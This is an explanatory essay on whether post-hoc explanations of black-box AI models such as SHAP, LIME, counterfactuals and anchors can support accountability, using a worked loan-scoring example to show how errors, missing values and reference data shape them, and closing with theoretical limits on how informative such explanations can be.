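# Can explanations of black-box AI models be trusted for accountability, and how do they depend on data quality?

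## Black-box models, explanations and the data behind them

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model produced a particular output, such as why it scored a borrower as a bad risk. Lenders, courts and hospitals use models whose workings people cannot follow, and laws in the United States and the European Union require reasons for some of the resulting decisions. Many regulators and researchers also treat explanations as a main means of accountability, in which one party must justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. How much explanations can contribute to accountability depends on the methods that produce them and on the data that the methods and models use.

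An explanation can describe a model's calculation accurately and still be wrong about the person. For example, a lender might use a model to score a woman's loan application, turn her down, and write to her that her income is low and she has paid late three times. Even if the letter describes the calculation perfectly, it may be wrong about her, because somebody entered the late payments by mistake or because people with her record usually repay. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

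### How a model becomes a black box

A lender builds such a model from records of its past loans. Each record contains the borrower's features (the input variables, such as income) and a label for whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible, and the lender tests the model on records held back from training. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to train a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would default. A logistic regression is a standard formula that weights the features and adds them up.

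An invented model with two features is enough to follow the arithmetic:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.03 \times (\text{income} - 30) - 0.10 \times (\text{late payments} - 1)$$

Income is in thousands. The average applicant earns 30 and has one late payment, so the average score is 0.5. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.40 or more. The weights 0.03 and 0.10 come from training. The woman in the example earns 24 and has three late payments, so she scores 0.12.

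Anyone can check that sum, so the loan formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The loan formula would be a black box to the applicant if the lender kept it secret. Publishing a model would not help if it were too complicated to comprehend. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, worked with a lending model made of 400 decision trees. A single tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests and easy to read, but the prediction combines all 400, which is too many for anyone to follow. Deep neural networks, with their millions of interacting numbers, are even harder to understand.

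### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. The four kinds below can all be produced without access to the model's internals. The method feeds altered applications to the model, records the scores and builds the explanation from them.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a number for its share in the output. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the players. For feature $i$ the share is

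$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from a sample of other people. The bracket is the change in that average when $i$ is also set to the applicant's value. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So SHAP sets the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in the expected score that occur when $i$ is set.

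With two features there are two orders. Before anything is known about the applicant, the expected score is 0.5. Adding her income lowers it to 0.32, and adding her late payments then lowers it to 0.12. In the other order, it falls to 0.30 and then to 0.12. Either way, income contributes −0.18 and late payments −0.20. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each contribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which here gives 0.03 × (24 − 30) = −0.18 and −0.10 × (3 − 1) = −0.20. The order starts to matter once features interact. Suppose a model took 0.40 off the score only for people with both a low income and late payments, and the applicant was compared with someone who had neither. Each order would attribute the full drop to whichever feature came last, and SHAP would average the two orders to give each feature −0.20.

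The number of groups $S$ doubles with every added feature and exceeds half a million with 20 features, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of groups. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs on the same applicant with different random seeds can therefore produce different lists of important features.

LIME works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of the case, ask the black box for its output on each, and weight each version by its closeness to the original. They then fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few features, by minimising

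$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The fitted weights are the explanation. Because the loan model is a straight line everywhere, LIME would simply find its weights again. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite guarantees of this kind for LIME and SHAP on linear models, though their own proofs about complex models are far less encouraging.

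A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the decision, rather than dividing the result into shares. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but there are usually several candidates. The woman with a score of 0.12 would have got her loan with an income of about 33,400 and the same three late payments, or with her present income and no late payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help people more than the single closest one.

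An anchor is a rule that, when it holds, leads the model to give the same output in nearly all cases, whatever the remaining features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set the threshold at 95% in their 2018 paper. In one of their examples, a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less was enough for their lending model to predict "bad loan". In the invented model, "income of 26 or less and at least one late payment" always leads to refusal. An anchor states which other applicants it covers, while a list of weights leaves the reader to guess. However, an anchor doesn't show how close the applicant came to approval.

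### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the phenomenon

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. In a simple example of failure from Martens and colleagues, a lender cites "employment stability", which its model does not use. Rudin discusses a subtler problem with programs that predict rearrest. Most of them use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race, but all three are correlated in the data. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce many of the predictions and still misdescribe how the program calculates them, so agreement between outputs is weaker evidence of fidelity than it may seem.

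*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so an explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong decision.

An explanation has fidelity to the phenomenon if it is also true of the real process the model is meant to predict, in this case who repays loans. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not guarantee this, because they describe the decision-maker's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". They give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person deserves it.

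Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin found a real case of the same kind when they applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. The explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The explanation was informative about the program and exposed a fault in the data that the accuracy figure did not show, but it was worthless as an account of how atheists write.

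SHAP itself has two versions that differ in a similar way. Both need values for the features outside $S$. The interventional version draws them from the sample without regard to the applicant's known values, while the observational version draws them only from people who share those values. Chen and colleagues show the difference with the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and a case where every feature equals 1. If the features are independent, both versions give shares of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the observational version moves credit from $x_3$ to $x_2$, and the shares approach 1, 2.5 and 2.5 as the correlation nears 1. The observational version can also credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on US health survey data with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs, and the observational version gave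 a share to body mass index, which was not an input.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. In their LendingClub test, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. For a linear model, this result nearly follows from the arithmetic, since the interventional ranking orders features by how much moving them to the average would change the output. Their other test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. They call this property being "true to the data", but an explanation with this property can still misrepresent the phenomenon, because if it follows the correlations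 in a faulty dataset, it will reproduce the faults.

### Where the data enter

Data affect an explanation in three ways. First, training data determine the model's weights. If the lender's old records had understated how often late payers default, training might have produced a weight of 0.05 for late payments instead of 0.10. SHAP would then have reported a contribution of −0.10, which would have been completely faithful to the model.

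Reference data are the sample that an explanation method compares a case with or uses to replace the features it removes. SHAP needs them to compute $v(S)$, and the search for anchors needs them too. For tabular data, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin hold the features named in the rule fixed and fill in the others from a validation dataset. Someone has to choose this sample, and the choice changes the result. Suppose the lender compared the woman only with applicants whose average income is 24, the same as hers, and who average one late payment. The starting point would be 0.32, income would contribute nothing, and late payments would account for the whole gap between 0.32 and her score, which would still be 0.12. Both explanations are correct for their own comparison groups, but a letter that omits the group leaves her unable to tell what "low income" means.

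The third route is the record of the person being judged. Suppose the woman never paid late and the three late payments belong to somebody with a similar name. Her score should have been 0.5 − 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.42, and the lender should have approved her. The explanation she received (−0.18 for income, −0.20 for late payments) matched the model exactly, so no test of its fidelity to the model could have revealed that the second reason was false.

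It also showed her which entry to dispute. Wachter and colleagues argue more generally that a person who does not know which data mattered may have to check everything the company holds, possibly tens of thousands of items. But the help depends on which faithful explanation she gets. A letter stating only that an income of 33,400 would have been enough is equally true of the model, but it would lead her to look for a better-paid job. The SHAP figures could also mislead her, because the −0.20 measures her against the average applicant, who has one late payment. If she cancels it, she gets 0.32 and may think the dispute is not worth the trouble. Measured against her true record of no late payments, the error lowered her score by 0.30, which is enough to reverse the decision.

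Mistakes of this sort become more likely as records grow longer. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts consult about the risk of rearrest and that uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries (an illustrative rate, not a measured one), more than half of the forms would contain at least one error. With 130 entries per form and independent errors, about 73% would.

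### Missing values

Some entries are missing rather than wrong. Most models need a value for every feature, so someone has to fill the gaps, and doing so with estimates is called imputation. The crudest method inserts the feature's average. If the woman's income were missing, the lender would enter 30, her score would be 0.30 with the three recorded late payments, and SHAP would give income a contribution of exactly zero. That zero would look like a finding about her income, even though the lender didn't know it. If she actually earned 40, her score would have been 0.60 with the correct income.

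A better estimate uses the other features, for example the typical income of people of the same age and occupation, but it is still a single number used as if it had been observed. In *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, Austin, White and colleagues (2021) describe multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and pools the results. The spread between the results shows the uncertainty. The paper reports that 20 to 100 completed datasets are now common. If just three versions gave the woman incomes of 24, 31 and 36, she would score 0.12, 0.33 and 0.48, and income would contribute −0.18, +0.03 and +0.18. The sign of income's contribution, and the decision itself, would depend on a value that nobody had observed. On real datasets too, *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024)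 found that the choice of imputation method can change SHAP values considerably.

How good an estimate of a missing value is depends on why the value is missing, and statisticians distinguish three situations. Data are missing completely at random if the gap is unrelated to anything about the person, as when a laboratory loses a blood sample. The people with gaps then resemble everybody else. Data are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the dataset contains. In Austin and colleagues' example, doctors order a test less often for older patients, and everyone's age is on file. The name misleads people, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, because missing and observed values can differ systematically, provided that other observed variables fully account for the differences.

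Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Income is a standard example, because richer people are less willing to report it. If a lender filled these gaps using the incomes of applicants who did report them, its estimates for the other applicants would be too low, and those estimates would then appear in explanations as reasons for refusal. Austin and colleagues add that no test on the data can distinguish this from data missing at random. Someone who knows how the gaps arose has to judge which it is.

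## Why explanations are thought to make AI accountable, and the main objections

Lawmakers and researchers expect so much of explanations because giving reasons is part of what accountability means. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor that must justify its conduct and a forum that can question and judge it. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits a lender that must answer to a regulator or a court.

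Publishing information is not enough to satisfy this definition, because an organisation can publish something that nobody in particular ever examines. The actor must also risk consequences, although these need not be formal penalties, and a body other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, secure redress without the power to punish anyone. In the loan example, the lender is accountable, not its model. The lender's conduct includes choosing and training the model and checking the records that go into it, so an account of the model's calculation covers only part of what the lender has to justify.

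The argument that explanations make AI accountable has four premises:

1. A decision-maker is accountable only if it gives reasons for its decisions.
2. When a model makes the decision, an explanation of its output supplies those reasons.
3. The person affected, or an overseer acting for that person, can understand the reasons and test them.
4. If the reasons turn out to be false or bad, the person or the overseer can obtain a remedy.

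The argument remains common. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), for instance, argues that people can assign responsibility for harm caused by an AI system only if they can trace its reasoning.

### The case for explanations

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, start from what US law requires of human decision-makers. They find that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is some reason to suspect an error, and it would be useful to know about that error. The rules on who must explain a decision vary a great deal. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. But the content of explanations is fairly consistent, because people usually want to know whether and how certain factors affected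 the outcome. A useful explanation therefore answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently.

A black box can meet this standard even if nobody understands its internals. An examiner can find out whether race directly affected a loan decision by changing the race in the application, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. The same test on the invented loan formula would show that the woman's late payments were decisive, and the lender would not have to reveal the formula.

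Doshi-Velez and colleagues also describe how a regulator could measure an explanation's fidelity. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that predicts the model's output. The rule is faithful if its predictions match the model's for the case in question and for slightly altered versions of it. A regulator could count how often the two disagree and require agreement in some proportion of cases. Models have an advantage over people, who are often wrong about why they decided something, because anyone with the stored inputs can rerun a model exactly. The paper concludes that AI systems should, for now, meet the same standard of explanation as people, which would stop decision-makers from using AI systems to avoid accountability.

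Explaining a decision takes planning and data that the operator may not have. The operator must store the inputs to each decision and record the characteristics that somebody may later ask about. A model can infer a person's age or sex from shopping habits, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the stand-ins for age in a dataset that has never recorded age. A lender that avoids collecting sensitive data may therefore be unable to show that its model does not discriminate.

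Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that most of the value lies in helping people get a different decision. They report that Wachter and colleagues concede that contesting a decision probably requires understanding its logic, and that the one example of a counterfactual supporting a challenge involves inaccurate or missing data. That example matches the case of the woman with the false late payments. If the payments were real and she thought the model punished them too harshly, a counterfactual would give her little to argue with. It would tell her how to do better under the lender's rules. Selbst and Barocas object that this moves responsibility for a bad outcome from the designers of the system to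 the people it affects.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives the argument a moral foundation. People who cannot avoid an institution and are subject to its authority need to be able to speak up for their interests, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. The paper calls this informed self-advocacy and argues that it is impossible without explanations. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to explain why.

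Vredenburgh thinks people are owed a broad description of the rule behind a decision and the reasons for having that rule. A full account of the calculation is usually unnecessary. For example, the Australian government used a program to find welfare overpayments, and its flaw is clear from the rule alone. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and the program issued false debt notices.

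The Australian rule was simple enough to state in a sentence. Neural networks have no such rule, so Vredenburgh relies on methods that build a simpler model to imitate the complex one. For these systems, the right to explanation rests on the premise that the imitations supply the system's reasons, a premise many critics reject.

### Whether an explanation gives the model's reasons

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be equal to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Other explanations leave out too much to be informative. Rudin shows a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels a network relied on, for a photograph of a dog. The highlighted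 areas look essentially the same whether the map is supposed to explain the answer "Siberian husky" or the answer "transverse flute". Rudin would prefer to call such explanations summaries of predictions.

The argument works well against methods like LIME, which replace the black box with a simpler model. It does not show that every statement about a black box is inaccurate. "You would have been approved with no late payments" can be exactly true of a network with millions of parameters, and anyone with access can check it by running the network once. Such a statement is incomplete, but it can still be what someone needs.

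Some philosophers accept that explanations misdescribe the model but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be partly false, because leaving out or distorting minor influences can make the important ones easier to see. On this view, LIME is a simplified scientific model of another model, and it can produce understanding without perfect fidelity. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the philosopher Páez to this effect. It adds that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements.

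Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept the comparison with science but find it less reassuring. Newtonian physics is false at very large and very small scales, but it serves engineers well because they know where it stops working. People who receive a local approximation usually do not know its limits, and researchers seldom test or document them. The comparison therefore supports giving approximations to people who know their limits, such as the engineers who maintain a model. It gives much less support for giving them to a refused borrower, who sees one explanation of one decision and cannot tell how far it applies.

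Rudin's solution is to use interpretable models in the first place. The usual objection is that they are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. According to Rudin, COMPAS is no more accurate at predicting rearrest than a list of three rules about age and past crimes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it helped the team find and correct faults in the dataset, which improved the predictions.

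Both examples use tables of meaningful features, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in tasks like image recognition. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations. But they argue that interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that lawmakers should openly acknowledge this trade-off. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that many fields can no longer choose an interpretable model as Rudin recommends, because institutions now build their services around large language models, and a decision tree cannot do the same work.

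Leonelli proposes an alternative to post-hoc explanations in which a language model extracts the facts of a case from documents and a Bayesian network draws the conclusion. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, so an applicant for a benefit could object to a particular link. The proposal still has hard problems to solve, including how to translate ordinary language reliably into the network's variables.

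Credit scoring is different, since much of the data is already in tables. A lender that prefers a black box here should be able to show how much accuracy it gains. The false late payments would have lowered the woman's score under an interpretable model too, but she could have recalculated it without them and seen that she should have been approved.

### When the two sides have opposed interests

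Companies have a commercial reason to avoid interpretable models. Rudin notes that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple published rule instead. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, apply similar reasoning to explanations. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan, however, can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated, so it has an interest in giving one that leaves the applicant nothing to contest.

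This matters more because a decision can have more than one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations in realistic applications are so ambiguous that the provider has many to choose from. Even with the simple loan formula, the lender can choose between a true letter about income and a true letter about late payments. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that post-hoc explanations can be manipulated. The objection therefore applies both to the premise that explanations supply the reasons and to the premise that the recipient can test them.

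Explanations are difficult to test even when the provider is honest. Watson (2022) observes in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that the great majority of explanation methods do not estimate how often they are wrong. Without an error rate, someone given two conflicting explanations has little basis for preferring one.

One reply is to take the choice of explanation away from the provider. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest treating the explanation system as separate from the AI system, so that independent firms could specialise in explanations. They expect few technical difficulties if regulators specify in advance which factors people may ask about. Bordt and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because an outside examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would usually learn more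 by testing the decisions directly.

In an individual dispute, however, testing a decision can also explain it. An examiner who removes the three late payments and reruns the model tests whether the refusal depended on them, and the result is also a counterfactual explanation. The lender has no discretion over this explanation, because the applicant's complaint determined what to test. Bordt and colleagues show that explanations are poor evidence about a lender when the lender selects them.

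The distinction Bordt and colleagues draw also limits the medical defence of explanations. Hatherley and colleagues rely partly on a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with the help of highlighted images. But a radiologist and the developer of a diagnostic tool both want the right diagnosis, and Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis, to a degree, as a setting in which interests align. The success of explanations in that setting doesn't show that they work between a bank and a person it has turned down, and it may not even carry over to the same hospital once a patient sues.

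### Causes and justifications

An explanation can be accurate and honestly chosen and still not be the kind of reason the law requires. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, bases this objection on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what supports it. SHAP or LIME might show that an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, which identifies a cause but does not explain why the lender is allowed to count age against anyone. Górski argues that consumers tend to get either too little information, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights unconnected to their circumstances, so companies formally comply with the rules while consumers learn nothing useful. Górski proposes reading the right to explanation in EU law broadly, so that it includes a legal justification.

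The objection shows that knowing the causes of a decision is not enough, but people still need to know them to challenge a justification. Górski acknowledges that an applicant who learns that a model penalises age can use that fact in court. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, similarly describes most explainability research as a way to let people assess whether a decision is justified. A justification without the causes would be worse because it is easy to invent, as when the lender cites employment stability but its model does not use it. The lender needs to identify the factors that changed the outcome and then defend using them.

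Vredenburgh reaches much the same position while defending explanations, using the example of Kyle Behm. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same information would have done nothing, because non-experts can rarely tell that a criterion is bad without hearing why the employer considers it relevant.

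Whether a factor is a good reason for a decision also depends on facts outside the model. As Watson summarises her view, the philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that a model is opaque because of "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting it to what it is supposed to represent, and not simply because it is complex. The woman cannot tell, even from the transparent loan formula, whether people who pay late default more often or whether the records used to set its weights were any good. Sullivan's objection therefore challenges the premise that people can test the reasons they are given.

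An explanation can still show which of a model's learned associations needs evidence. Selbst and Barocas describe a model that predicted outcomes for patients with pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients came to hospital earlier and received faster and more intensive treatment, so fewer of them died. Using the model to decide who could safely wait would have endangered asthmatic patients. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read what the model had learned and already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia.

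People often lack that kind of background knowledge. Selbst and Barocas ask how doctors would have interpreted a model that linked pneumonia outcomes to skin cancer. They also discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that such people are informed consumers who make active choices, which is plausible but doesn't prove anything. In another case, LIME showed that a program was using snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal was in the snow, and realised that the explanation would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped.

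Selbst and Barocas conclude that explanations are "necessary but not sufficient", because people rely on intuition to judge whether a model should do what it does. Intuition catches obvious mistakes, but machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. For those patterns, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected. For example, a lender might have designed its model to minimise defaults or to maximise profit, and a list of feature contributions would not reveal which. Hatherley and colleagues similarly recommend that, in hospitals, each explanation come with information about the training data and the system's known weaknesses. With this documentation, the account covers the lender's own conduct, as Bovens's definition requires, and an overseer has a chance to find faults in the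 data that no explanation of the model could expose.

### Judging a system by its results

The remaining objection is that accountability may not need reasons. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, who criticises the demand for interpretability, identifies three worries behind it. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise them for medicine, doctors who do not understand a system may be unjustified in accepting its output, unable to detect discrimination, and unable to resolve a disagreement with it rationally. Evidence about a system's results can help with each worry. A doctor who knows how often a system is right, and for which patients, has grounds for accepting or overriding its advice. The bioethicist Alex John London has argued that opaque decisions are already common in medicine, and that verifying a method's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. Taylor (2023) goes further in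 *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to extract and that society should evaluate the outcomes instead.

Some wrongs can be detected only by comparing many decisions. A comparison of a few thousand decisions can reveal that a lender approves more men than women with similar finances, but an explanation of one refusal cannot. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept this, and also that requiring explanations could lead an organisation to reject a more accurate system. Where the stakes are low, they would sometimes prefer to monitor errors instead of requiring explanations.

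They reply that performance figures cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular case. If a lender's model is right about 95 applicants in 100, that figure does not show whether the woman is one of the 95 or one of the five. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommend statistical evidence where everyone can agree in advance on what counts as a good outcome, and explanations where the aims are less clear or the inputs may contain errors, as with the false late payments. Poor data also weaken performance figures, because a lender that measures accuracy against faulty records will not see the faults in its score.

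Objections based on results do show that people can get a remedy for harm without an explanation of the decision that caused it. Under US product liability law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages regardless of how the manufacturer chose the design. Lawmakers could treat some AI systems in the same way, which would give companies a motive to prevent harm even when nobody can explain a particular output.

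People can also be given reasons for a decision but no remedy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an explanation isn't worth producing if nobody can act on it, and the laws that require reasons differ in what they allow people to do next. The woman could receive an accurate account of her refusal, recognise that the late payments were not hers, and still need a court, a regulator or a complaints office with the power to make the lender reconsider her application.

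## Mathematical results on what an explanation can reveal

How much the woman could do with an accurate explanation also depends on what she can deduce from it. Researchers have proved limits on what an explanation can reveal, but each theorem rests on assumptions that real lending models and data may only partly meet.

### Two ways of averaging in SHAP

Chen and colleagues showed that the interventional and observational versions of SHAP can divide the same prediction differently among the features. The reason can be seen in a model that takes two features but ignores $x_2$, so that its output is $f(x) = x_1$. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the applicant's value is 1 for each.

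With neither feature fixed, the expected output is 0. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, it is 1 whatever happens to $x_2$. The versions disagree only about fixing $x_2$ alone. The interventional version draws $x_1$ from everybody and gets an average of 0. The observational version draws it only from people whose $x_2$ is also 1, and their average is 0.8 (assuming that the average of $x_1$ rises in a straight line with $x_2$, as it does for normally distributed features). Averaging over the two possible orders gives, for the interventional version,

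$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

and for the observational version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4$$

The contribution of 0 is true to the model, because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. The contribution of 0.4 reflects how much learning $x_2$ would shift someone's guess about the output, which depends on both the model and the population. An applicant deciding which entry to dispute needs the interventional version, since correcting $x_2$ would not change the output. A regulator who suspects that a postcode stands in for ethnicity might learn more from the observational version, although comparing the scores of different ethnic groups would be more direct. Both versions divide up the model's output, so neither shows whether $x_1$ predicts repayment.

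The interventional version also has a weakness, because it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal. Each real applicant would then get the same score from the model $f = x_1$ as from the model $f = x_2$, but interventional SHAP would credit only $x_1$ in the first model and only $x_2$ in the second. Günther and colleagues use data of this kind to prove that, for some classes of model, interventional SHAP reveals nothing about how the model treats people who could exist. They also note that most practical work uses this version because it is much easier to estimate.

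### When an explanation narrows down the model

A faithful explanation can still be useless. If the lender explained the woman's score of 0.12 by repeating the number, the explanation would be accurate, but she would learn nothing from it. Günther and colleagues therefore ask how much an explanation adds to what the recipient already knows about the model.

The recipient starts with a set of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Her score rules out every model that would have scored her differently. The models that remain form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then rules out the models that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

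$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. To calculate it, one picks $n$ people at random, labels each of them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many repetitions:

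$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\,\right]$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the label of the first person, $x_1$, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choice of people and labels. If the explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the remaining models can still treat other people in practically any way they could before. Ruling out a few models is therefore not enough. For example, the slope of a decision tree's output is zero almost everywhere, because the output changes only in jumps. Learning that the slope is zero at the woman's position excludes only the trees that have a jump exactly there.

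If the woman knew that the lender used a linear formula, her score and the weights 0.03 and −0.10 would fully determine the formula, and she could calculate anybody's score. But if the formula might also contain tiny, steep ripples, the slopes at her position might describe only a ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations, which report these slopes and which LIME approximates, are not informative in this case, however small the ripples are. In the proof, they take whichever function best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the woman until its slopes match the explanation. The bent function fits everyone else's labels as well as before.

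SHAP is harder to analyse because it draws on the model's behaviour across much of the population. But with $d$ features, it gives only $d$ equations for $2^d - 1$ unknown averages, so 20 features give 20 equations for more than a million unknowns. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and the model's output for people who share at least one exact feature value with that person, so a deep enough tree can give anyone else an arbitrary score without changing those values.

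The following table gives the main results.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | the slopes are limited and change gradually |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
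| Anchor with no exceptions | (no such result) | the model is a decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the score changes no faster than a known rate and the lender discloses the counterfactual's score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | (no such result) | the model is any decision tree or continuous function |

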